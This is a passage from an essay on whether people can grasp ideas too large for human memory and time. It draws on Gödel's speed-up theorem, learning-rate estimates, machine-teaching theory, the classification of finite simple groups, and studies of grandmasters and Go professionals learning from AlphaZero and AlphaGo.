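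Some incompressible truths may be useful, however. Suppose the guests at a large wedding have made demands about who sits where, and no seating plan satisfies them all. The host might want to know why. Sometimes the reason is short, such as three people who each insist on sitting next to the bride. But in a typical hard case, showing that every plan fails could take a very long search with no pattern to it. Aksenov and colleagues expect that no set of definitions could make the proof short for typical problems of this kind, though this depends on unproved assumptions about computation. If they are right, the host can learn that no plan works, but the only full explanation is the search.

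### Short statements with enormous proofs

Even a one-line statement may have no proof short enough for anyone to read. In 1936 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel announced what logicians now call his speed-up theorem. It compares two formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving things. One is strong enough for arithmetic, and the other is suitably stronger. For any rule a computer could use to enlarge a number, such as doubling it or raising 10 to its power, some theorem of the weaker system has a proof of some length n in the stronger system, but its shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than the number the rule produces from n.

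A sentence that refers to its own proofs shows how this can happen:

"This sentence has no proof in the system with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

Suppose the sentence did have a proof with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. The system could check that proof and so also prove that the sentence is false, which would be a contradiction. So if the system is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, the sentence has no proof that short and is therefore true. The system can also prove the sentence, because there are only finitely many texts with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and it can check that none of them is a proof of the sentence. But since the sentence is true, any proof of it in the system must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

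The argument in that paragraph took only a few lines because it assumed the system is consistent. Gödel had shown earlier that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A stronger system that takes the first system's consistency as an axiom can use the short argument.

A new axiom can help where a new definition can't, because it lets people prove things they could not prove before, while a definition only gives a short name to something the system can already express. Aksenov and colleagues cite a result by the Czech logician Pavel Pudlák about the statement that a system contains no contradiction shorter than k symbols. Within the system, the length of any proof of this statement grows at least as fast as the square root of k. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, that is roughly 10⁵⁰ symbols, and "no system of definitions can shortcut it".

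According to the speed-up theorem, a truth that would take longer than the age of the universe to derive from familiar principles may become easy to derive for someone who accepts a new one. But people need a reason to accept the new principle, and whatever principles they settle on, some short statements will have no proof from them that a human could read.

These examples are artificial, and Aksenov and colleagues call them logical curiosities. Nobody knows how many of the questions mathematicians care about are like them. Aksenov and colleagues also imagine that the shortest proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is 10¹⁰⁰ lines long. People could then fully understand the question but never read a proof of the answer. That would be close to the example Dennett asked McGinn for.

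### The human window

Description length measures how much someone has to store, but not how much work it takes to use it. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. But working out that move from the rules means searching through all the ways the game could continue, which no person or computer could do. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* describes the opposite extreme, a table listing the best move for every legal position. Looking up a move would be instant, but the table would need about 10⁵⁰ entries.

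Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought that people can understand a method only if it requires neither too much memorisation nor too much calculation. He called the range between these two extremes the human window.

Multiplication has a method that doesn't demand too much memory or calculation for a person. To multiply any two numbers below 1,000, someone could memorise every product, but there are nearly half a million, even without repeats such as 3 × 7 and 7 × 3. They could instead use repeated addition, which requires almost no memory but might take nearly a thousand additions. The school method requires memorising only the 36 products of the digits from 2 to 9, then doing at most nine small multiplications and some adding up. The concept of place notation makes this possible by splitting numbers into hundreds, tens and units, which leaves less to memorise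 than the first method and less to calculate than the second.

Van Emden and Vellino use Michie's terms for the two boundaries. A full search through the game is "human-intelligible", since people can see why it gives the right answer, but it is not "human-executable". A complete table is executable but not intelligible, because anyone can look up a move but can't tell from the entry why it is right. Michie developed the idea partly by studying chess endgames, for which computers had already produced complete tables. He wanted researchers to find out, for each task, whether any method lies inside the window, and did not assume that one always does.

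Michie worried about machines that people have to supervise. *The Creative Computer* (1984), which he wrote with Rory Johnston, describes a highly automated steel mill that opened in the Netherlands in 1975. The operators did not fully understand how the control programs worked, so they stood back until something had clearly gone wrong, and sometimes left the controls unattended. Output fell below that of mills with older controls. The new design was also a problem because it enclosed the steel, and the operators couldn't see it.

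*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a "cognitive window" that limits which rules people can learn and use. People must be able to find the rule among a limited number of possibilities and apply it without overloading working memory. The window differs from person to person, because a chunk that someone has already learned saves both memory and calculation. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) adds the conjecture that a machine's explanation can harm comprehension when learning it requires people to search through too many possible rules. If so, someone who receives such an explanation could understand less than someone who receives none.

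### Is a short explanation a clear one?

The neuroscientist Tony Zador considers compression central to understanding. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, which accompanies a map of the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he writes that "a theory small enough to run in your head" gives people the feeling of understanding. Newton's theory of gravity is a good example because it explains both the moon's orbit and an apple's fall with one force. Zador says a theory too big for anyone's head might predict just as well, but it would not feel like understanding.

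People can feel that they understand something when they don't, as they discover when they try to explain a zipper. But compression is also connected to real ability. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) describes a result from learning theory that a learner who can describe its data in fewer bits will do better on new cases. Someone who has memorised the reflection from glass at ten thicknesses knows only those ten facts, while someone who can turn and add Feynman's arrows has one rule that works for every thickness, as the third grade of grasp requires.

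Short explanations are often unclear. "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" has 11 words, but it is harder to follow than the 14-word version, "The dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died." Mathlib contains an entry of seven words and symbols that would expand to about 10⁴⁸ symbols, but its brevity doesn't help a reader who doesn't know the terms. The first million digits of π have a short description, but nobody can see a pattern by looking at them. Good teachers also make explanations longer by adding examples.

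Letovsky expects this objection. He accepts that there may be other criteria, but says it is "hard to dispute that size matters", and that qualities such as elegance and symmetry often make a proof shorter. He is right, but word count is the wrong measure of size. In the sentence about the rat, a reader has to hold three animals in mind before learning what any of them did. The longer version lets the reader finish with one animal before moving to the next, so they hold less in working memory at once. The seven-symbol entry is short only for a reader who already has the chunks. How hard an explanation is for a particular reader depends on how many chunks its hardest step needs at once, how many steps there are and how much calculation each step takes.

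Even that measure leaves out whether an idea helps with other results. Multiplying 59 by 509 and following Euclid's proof both take a few easy steps, but only the proof contains such an idea. A longer proof that introduces a widely useful concept may give people much more to understand than a short proof of one fact. So compression is a better account of understanding for a whole subject than for a single proof.

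When a superhuman idea seems too big, people will want to know whether a shorter version exists. No program can answer this for every string of symbols. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, find the first whose shortest description is more than a billion bits long, and print it. But that program would be a description of the string, and it would be much shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. For a proof in a fixed formal system, a computer could in principle try every shorter text, but even with an alphabet of ten symbols there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 symbols, which is too many to check. So mathematicians who fail to shorten a long proof usually can't tell whether no shorter proof exists or they are missing a concept.

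## How much can one person learn in a lifetime?

Following an explanation made of many easy steps takes little working memory, but the steps still take time. Someone who studies eight hours a day, 250 days a year, from age 20 to age 70 studies for 100,000 hours.

### A budget of 100,000 hours

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with more than 18,000 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, a person could read about 1.4 billion words in 100,000 hours, or about 14,000 books of 100,000 words each.

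People learn physics much more slowly than 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 400-word page would take less than two minutes, but a page of advanced mathematics can easily take an hour, because the reader has to check each step, try examples and go back for things they have forgotten. At an hour a page, a person could read only 100,000 pages in a lifetime, or 40 million words. Exercises reduce that further. If a 30-page chapter needs 140 exercises of five minutes each, it takes about 42 hours in all, so a person could finish 2,400 such chapters in a lifetime, or about 200 textbooks.

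People also forget, at widely varying rates. In the experiments that Thalheimer (2010) reviews in *How Much Do People Forget?*, learners forgot between 0% and 94% of what they learned. Even when they were tested three days to a week later, the losses ranged from 2% to 89%. According to AFT's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, students who learn more in a course still know more years later, and people can keep their knowledge fresh by returning to the subject. In 1975 the psychologist Harry Bahrick and his colleagues found that people could still recognise about 90% of their school classmates' names and faces 15 years after leaving. But they had seen those classmates almost every day for years, which is far more practice than most facts get. There are no good records of how well people remember most other facts. Subirana, Bagiati and Sarma (2017), in *On the Forgetting of College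 Academics*, point out that the major university rankings have no objective measure of what students retain in the long term.

A rough calculation suggests that a person could learn and retain about two million facts in 100,000 hours. Suppose a fact takes 40 seconds to learn and 10 seconds to review, and each review doubles the time until the next one is due. If the first review comes after one day, 14 reviews are enough to keep the fact for a whole career, for a total of three minutes per fact. The limit is much lower if the time between reviews never grows beyond a year. Reviewing 720,000 facts once would then fill a working year of 2,000 hours, leaving no time to learn more. For comparison, the Lean library Mathlib has more than 460,000 definitions and theorems, and few of them take only 40 seconds to learn.

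### Estimates in bits

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, tried to measure how much people store in memory, using experiments in which they read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and later took a memory test. As Merkle explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, he allowed for correct guesses and divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent. The result was about 2 bits a second for every kind of material, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Over a lifetime that comes to roughly a billion bits. Others had started from the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, but estimates of that number ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and nobody knew how much each synapse contributes to memory.

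At Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second, a person would retain 720 million bits, or 90 megabytes, from 100,000 hours of study. An English word carries only about 6 bits, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, so the 1.4 billion words a full-time reader could get through in that time contain about 8.6 billion bits. The reader would keep about a twelfth of that.

Most of the tests took place within days of the learning, so the lifetime figure is an extrapolation, and decades of forgetting could lower it. But tests on words and pictures also miss much of what people learn, such as how to ride a bicycle. The figure is based on how fast people store things in practice, and the brain might be able to hold far more than anyone has time to learn.

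Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, compared rates of thought and action across many activities. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) summarises their finding that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at roughly 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, makes about ten keystrokes a second, and each adds about one bit because English is predictable. At 10 bits a second, a person who forgot nothing could learn at most 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, in 100,000 hours.

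This rate counts only what changes the outcome of the task. For a typist, it leaves out how hard they press the keys, which doesn't change the text, and the work their brain does to keep them upright. The eyes also take in far more than 10 bits a second, and people may learn from some of that without noticing. These omissions matter more for learning to play tennis than for learning a theorem, because explanations mostly come as words, which arrive slowly.

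Both estimates measure how much information people take in, which is a poor guide to what they can do with it. Twenty words stating Newton's law of gravity carry about 120 bits, and a listener who knows enough mathematics can use them to calculate the orbits of all the planets. Twenty words from a telephone directory carry at least as many bits but only help the listener make a few calls. A billion bits is a tight limit for someone who has to store facts one by one, but it is enough to store a great many laws like Newton's.

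### What a perfect teacher can save

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples a perfect teacher would need. In their model, the pupil knows a family of possible rules, each of which sorts items into "yes" and "no". The teacher knows which rule is right and shows the pupil items with their correct answers until only that rule fits. The family's teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that can teach its hardest rule.

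Suppose 1,000 metal rods lie in order of thickness, and the thinner ones break under a certain weight while the thicker ones hold. A teacher can show the exact cut-off with two examples, the thickest rod that breaks and the thinnest that holds. A pupil without a teacher could find it in about ten tests by trying the middle rod, then the middle of the remaining range, and so on. A pupil who only sees results for rods picked at random has to wait until the same two rods come up, which takes 1,500 picks on average. Zhu (2012) makes a similar comparison in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* to argue that teaching needs its own theory.

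The savings can be much larger. Suppose mushrooms vary in 100 features, each present or absent, and a mushroom is poisonous if it has three particular features and safe otherwise. The teacher first shows a poisonous mushroom with only those three features, which proves that the other 97 aren't needed. The teacher then shows three safe mushrooms, each missing a different one of the three, which proves that all three are needed. After these four examples, the pupil can classify more than 10³⁰ possible kinds of mushroom.

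Now suppose there are 1,000 species that follow no pattern, and the pupil knows only that at most one is poisonous. If one is, the teacher only has to point to it. If none is, the teacher must show that all 1,000 are safe, because the pupil could still suspect any species left out. So the teaching dimension is 1,000, although the family contains only 1,001 rules. Goldman and Kearns prove that in cases like this a single rule makes the teaching dimension large. Without the rule that no species is poisonous, one example would always be enough.

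A real teacher would just say that none of the 1,000 species is poisonous. The pupil would then know the answer on trust, but would still have to go through the list to see why it is true. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists several later models, some of which assume a more capable pupil. In one, called recursive teaching, the pupil can reason that a teacher with a poisonous species to show would have shown it, so "none" becomes easy to teach. But this doesn't help if any combination of the species might be poisonous. Each species is then a separate fact, and the teacher has to go through all 1,000 whichever combination is right.

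Real lessons take longer than these figures suggest. The model's pupil never forgets an example, sees at once which rules it eliminates, and already knows the family of possible rules. For people, learning that family often takes most of the effort. Someone who doesn't know that thicker rods are stronger learns almost nothing from the two rods at the cut-off. Goldman and Kearns also show that the smallest set of examples can be very hard to compute, so even a teacher who knows the right rule may not find the shortest lesson. Still, the model shows why explanation can save a lot of time on ideas with structure but little on, say, 1,000 unconnected facts, since even a superhuman teacher would have to state all of them.

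### Inventors start later and know less outside their field

If people have limited time to learn and knowledge keeps growing, newcomers must either study longer or learn a smaller part of it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), he looked for signs of it in 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999, and collected the birth dates of about 55,000 of the inventors.

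Jones found both responses. Inventors' average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents, which he interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories he examined. He also notes that over the twentieth century, Nobel Prize winners finished their doctorates and did their prize-winning work later in life.

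Contrary to what Jones expected, inventors in fields with more to learn hardly started later than others. In 31 of the 36 categories, the average age at first patent was about 29. Average team size varied much more, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones attributes this to career choice. Few people would enter a field that demanded ten more years of study than another for the same reward, so people train for about the same time in every field. Where there is more to learn, they learn a narrower part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

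Patents are an indirect measure of learning. Teams might also have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, or because companies began listing more people on each application. The age data cover only inventors whose birth dates Jones could find, and these were not a random sample. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis published a better test in 2016. When the Soviet Union collapsed, a large body of Soviet mathematics suddenly became available in the West. If the burden of knowledge is real, team size and specialisation should have increased most in the subfields where Soviet work was strongest, and they did.

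Economists quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2018) estimate that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep its economy growing steadily. A growing burden of knowledge could be part of the cause, but productivity would also fall if researchers had made the easy discoveries first.

The inventors Jones studied started later each decade, so better teaching did not fully make up for the growth of knowledge. But the delay was small, because people mostly adapted by learning less outside their own specialty. Specializing works well enough when a team can divide up an invention, but less well when one person has to understand the whole idea.

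### A proof that few people know

The longest proof that humans have written concerns symmetry. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be undone, so they form a group. Mathematicians can break any finite group down into simple groups, somewhat as they can break a whole number down into primes. The proof shows that every finite simple group either belongs to one of three well-described kinds or is one of 26 exceptions, a result known as the classification of finite simple groups. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

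The hard part is proving that the list is complete. There are infinitely many candidates, so nobody could check them one at a time. Mathematicians instead suppose that a group is missing from the list, take the smallest such group, and show case by case that it can't exist. According to Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics*, the argument fills between 10,000 and 15,000 pages in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians. Around 1980 the specialists agreed that the proof was finished. They later found that one large case had only been partly done, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing part, more than 1,200 pages long, in 2004.

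In 2015, Scientific American's *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes* suggested that four mathematicians, aged between 66 and 71, might be the only people alive who understood the proof. One of them, Smith, worried that "we could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Another, Ronald Solomon, had studied the proof for his entire career but still said, "I don't know that anyone has read everything."

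Still, a determined person could probably follow the whole proof in a lifetime, though they would have little time left for anything else. At 238 words a minute, just reading 15,000 pages of 400 words would take about ten weeks full-time. Studying them would take seven and a half years at an hour a page, or 30 years at four hours a page. Scientific American reports that many younger mathematicians regard the problem as finished and want to work on something new, so the case shows how few people will spend most of a career on one idea.

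Having so few readers makes a proof less reliable. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its engineers and mathematicians, had translated the whole proof into Lean in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair. The most serious was in the 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem, which the classification depends on. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that this proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. Axiom proved the theorem another way, but specialists had relied on the faulty argument for 40 years.

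The Lean version settles whether the classification is correct, but it is even harder for a person to read. It has 43.1 million lines and, according to the project page, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, 2.05 million separate declarations. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 120,000 hours, more than the whole lifetime budget.

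### Textbooks, reference books and longer lives

Better explanations can make an idea much quicker to learn. In 1799 the Italian mathematician Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. The argument had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages. Solomon and others have been rewriting the classification of finite simple groups since the 1980s, aiming to reduce it to 3,000 or 4,000 pages, which would take about two years to study at an hour a page. They have published ten volumes so far.

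Rewriting of this kind can shorten explanations that are long because of repetition, poor organisation or a missing concept, but not a list of unconnected facts. Someone also has to understand the long version well enough to improve it, and for the classification that has taken the same few people decades. An AI that understood the proof could rewrite it much faster, if it could also tell which version people would find easier.

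Looking things up saves even more time, since nobody needs to memorise the boiling points of 10,000 liquids when a table lists them. People can therefore grasp ideas that draw on more facts than they could memorise, as long as they need only a few at a time. Mathematicians already use the classification of finite simple groups this way. To prove something about all finite groups, they can sometimes reduce the question to simple groups and check each kind on the list. They can do this while knowing almost nothing about the theorem's proof, and Solomon complains that most people treat the proof as "a black box".

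To look something up, a person has to know what to look for. Among 1,000 facts there are 499,500 pairs, and someone who has learned none of the facts has no reason to suspect that a particular pair is connected. A doctor who has never heard of drug interactions, for example, won't think to check a reference book for them. Looking things up helps less with an idea that connects many facts, because the reader needs enough of them in memory to see why the connection matters. A teacher can point out the connection, but a reader who looks up each fact as it comes may forget the first before reaching the last.

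With a longer life, people could grasp ideas that are out of reach only because they take too long to learn. Someone who could study for 100 years instead of 50 could learn the classification and still have time for a normal career. Better memory would help with ideas that need many facts. In the earlier calculation, each fact took 180 seconds, including 140 for reviews, so a person who never forgot could learn nine million facts instead of two million. Neither change would let people hold more parts in mind at once, so steps that are too complicated for them now would remain so.

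Brain implants may not let people learn much faster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that extra electrodes could carry more signals without making people form their next thought much faster. If so, a reader could receive a textbook through an implant in a second but still need years to understand it.

Even a much longer life would barely help a person learn the largest unstructured ideas. A table of the best move in every chess position, for example, would have more than 10⁴⁴ entries. Reading one entry a second, a person could get through 360 million in 100,000 hours. If they lived a thousand times as long and forgot nothing, they would get through 360 billion, still almost none of the table.

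## What have people learned from game programs that no human can beat?

People can study how a superhuman program plays and try to work out its ideas, though nobody could memorize the best move in every chess position. Experts have studied chess and Go for centuries, so a good idea that surprises the best of them is probably new to humans. Because the program plays better than any human, researchers can use it to grade people's answers.

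### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The research company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of chess and let it learn by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations of the game. Each layer of the network represents the position as a long list of numbers, and the evaluation comes from the last layers.

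Some of these numbers correspond to things human players look for. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read out of the network, although it was not trained on human games. This fits Minsky's argument that different minds will arrive at the same simple ideas. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts, such as control of the centre, could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. Some of what makes such a network strong may therefore not correspond to any human concept.

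Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas of this kind in AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to people. They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

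AlphaZero's search provided the evidence for which directions matter. In any position, the search explores many lines of play and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues looked for weights v that give the preferred line a higher score than an inferior line at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in the inferior one. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many sets of weights satisfy the inequality, so the method picks one whose weights are as close to zero as possible, which leaves few of them nonzero. To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength picked different moves as best.

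Most of the directions Schut and colleagues found were no use for teaching, because some matched familiar ideas and others fitted only a single position. They therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. When a concept could be taught, the student learned faster than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Brief training on a few positions could improve its play on a concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

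Schut and colleagues then filtered for novelty. They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in games between grandmasters. They kept only the directions that they could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 27.1% of those that remained.

Chess players can't interpret a list of weights, so the lessons consisted of examples. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the lines of play behind them. Finally, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told them which puzzles shared one. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

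| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where a pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3 anyway. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

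Any club player can follow that explanation, although a world-class grandmaster had missed the idea. But the explanation covers only one puzzle. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues say it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

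### What the grandmasters' scores can show

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because with eight gains and two losses adding up to 11 extra puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The improvement is still probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the reported figure were right.

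A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group, although the student network did. They may have improved only because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that players at this level already look for moves that are not obvious. A comparison with grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

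The failures are hard to interpret because the players got no verbal explanation. A player who gets nothing from four examples might understand the idea at once if a coach put it into words. The study time was fixed, and the players could not use AlphaZero to find out what was wrong with the moves they preferred. Whether a player chooses AlphaZero's move is also a rough measure of understanding. *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

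The study suggests that some of the best players in the world can use superhuman ideas in positions they haven't seen, which is the third grade of grasp. It provides little evidence about the hardest ideas, because Schut and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that were easy to teach, at least to a network. Neither the players nor the researchers reached the fourth grade, because they couldn't state a concept fully enough to rebuild it.

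### Did Go players understand AlphaGo's moves or copy them?

Go players place black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo estimated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost to a later version in 2017. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

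Human players have not caught up with the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* rates AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, at 5,185 and reports that no human has passed 3,900. By the usual rating formula, a player 1,285 points behind can expect to win about one game in 1,600.

Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one such program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After the programs arrived, players also made more moves that had never appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have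 encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new moves.

The timing supports this. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also measured the quality of professionals' moves. According to *Computers and chess masters*, which reviews the results, quality was fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The grandmaster study had no such comparison.

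Players could be making better moves from memory alone. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human players have chosen the same moves as the programs much more often since 2017, and raises the possibility that they copy the programs' solutions and pass them on. Copying is easiest in the opening, because every game starts from an empty board and a player can use a memorised sequence many times. Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, which is consistent with copying. Even a move that is new to the record of human games can be copied, because the player may have found it on a computer before the game.

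Still, professionals probably understand some of what they copy. Opponents can leave a memorised sequence at any point, and a player who knows only the sequence then has to find the next move alone. If professionals had no idea why their new openings worked, opponents would soon have exploited this. Players can also try the moves a program rejected and see how it would refute them, which the grandmasters in the chess study could not do.

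We can't tell from game records how much professionals understand, because the records don't show what each player had memorised. A better test would be to take a position in which a professional plays the program's move, shift one stone so that the move no longer works, and see whether the professional still plays it. Someone who knows what the move is for should notice that it now fails.

### Perfect answers without reasons

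Computers have produced complete tables of perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces. The program that builds a table works backwards from checkmate, first marking every position in which a move gives checkmate as a win in one. If every legal move in a position lets the opponent win, it marks that position as lost. It repeats these steps until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) reports that public tables now cover endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves.

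Endgame tables have overturned human judgements. Chess theorists had long considered two bishops against a knight a draw, but in 1983 the American computer scientist Ken Thompson produced a table showing that the bishops generally win. Some of these wins take longer than the 50 moves that the rules normally allow without a capture or a pawn move.

The British endgame expert John Roycroft was among those the tables corrected. In 1960 he composed a puzzle in which White appears to draw by promoting a pawn to a knight instead of a queen, and he included it in a book in 1972. *Tablebase 1* (2009), a chess blog post, compares his solution with a table and shows that his final position, supposedly a draw, is a win for Black in 94 moves. The two alternatives he gave for White's last move also lose, in 50 and 58 moves.

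Roycroft worked with Donald Michie on the ending that Thompson had solved. He could use the table to look up the best move in any position and check any theory he formed. Few people were better prepared to learn the ending, but he only partly mastered it.

He could not have memorised the table. If the two bishops stand on squares of opposite colours, there are about 232 million ways to place the five pieces. Treating rotations and mirror images as the same reduces this to about 29 million, still more than ten times as many facts as a person could learn and retain in a lifetime of study. To play the ending well, he needed a much shorter set of principles, which the table did not contain.

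Researchers have tried to describe chess endings more briefly by having programs turn them into decision trees, which reach a verdict on a position through a chain of questions. According to *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, chess experts had difficulty understanding these trees because of their complexity.

Roycroft's difficulty is good evidence that correct answers alone are not enough to understand the ending, even for an expert who can consult a perfect source. It is much weaker evidence that humans can't understand the ending at all, because nobody explained it to him and he had to discover the principles, if there are any, himself.

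### When a machine's rule makes people better or worse

Michie wanted programs to provide the missing explanation, and in 1988 he proposed three standards for machine learning. Under the weak standard, a program's predictions improve as it gets more data. The strong standard also requires it to state in symbols, such as written rules, what it has learned. Under the ultra-strong standard, it must also teach these rules to people, who must then do better than people who studied only the data.

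Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether Metagol, a program that writes logical rules to fit examples, could meet the ultra-strong standard. People who saw only the examples could not work out the relation between the items, but people who were given Metagol's definition could apply it correctly. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some concepts are hard for people to learn from examples but easy to understand from an abstract explanation.

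The wording of a rule also matters. One of their sample programs defines X as p of Y if X is p1 of someone who is p1 of Y, and X as p1 of Y if X is Y's father or mother. It takes a moment to see that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent". In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that how well people understood a program depended on its complexity and on whether it used invented terms without meaningful names. A machine could therefore learn a simple idea and still express it in a way that few people could follow.

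*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* showed that a correct rule can also do harm. The researchers first tried teaching strategies for noughts and crosses, but saw no consistent effect. They thought this was because many adults already played well, while the German schoolchildren in one trial were overwhelmed by the information. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories and win by holding all three on an island or three with the same resource. Each territory corresponds to a square in noughts and crosses, but few players would notice.

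A program learned to win and wrote rules for positions that the player could win in one, two or three moves. The rules count pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In terms of noughts and crosses, they are:

- **To win in one move**, complete a line.
- **To win in two moves**, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- **To win in three moves**, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it. The block must leave you with no pairs and in a position that you can win in two moves.

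For example, suppose X has the top-left and bottom-right corners and O has the centre and the top-right corner. Taking the bottom-left corner blocks O's diagonal and gives X two pairs, one on the left side and one along the bottom. O can block only one of them.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online who had scored neither very high nor very low on a first test. All of them saw the right answers to nine practice questions, and half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on the program's rules. Both groups then took another test.

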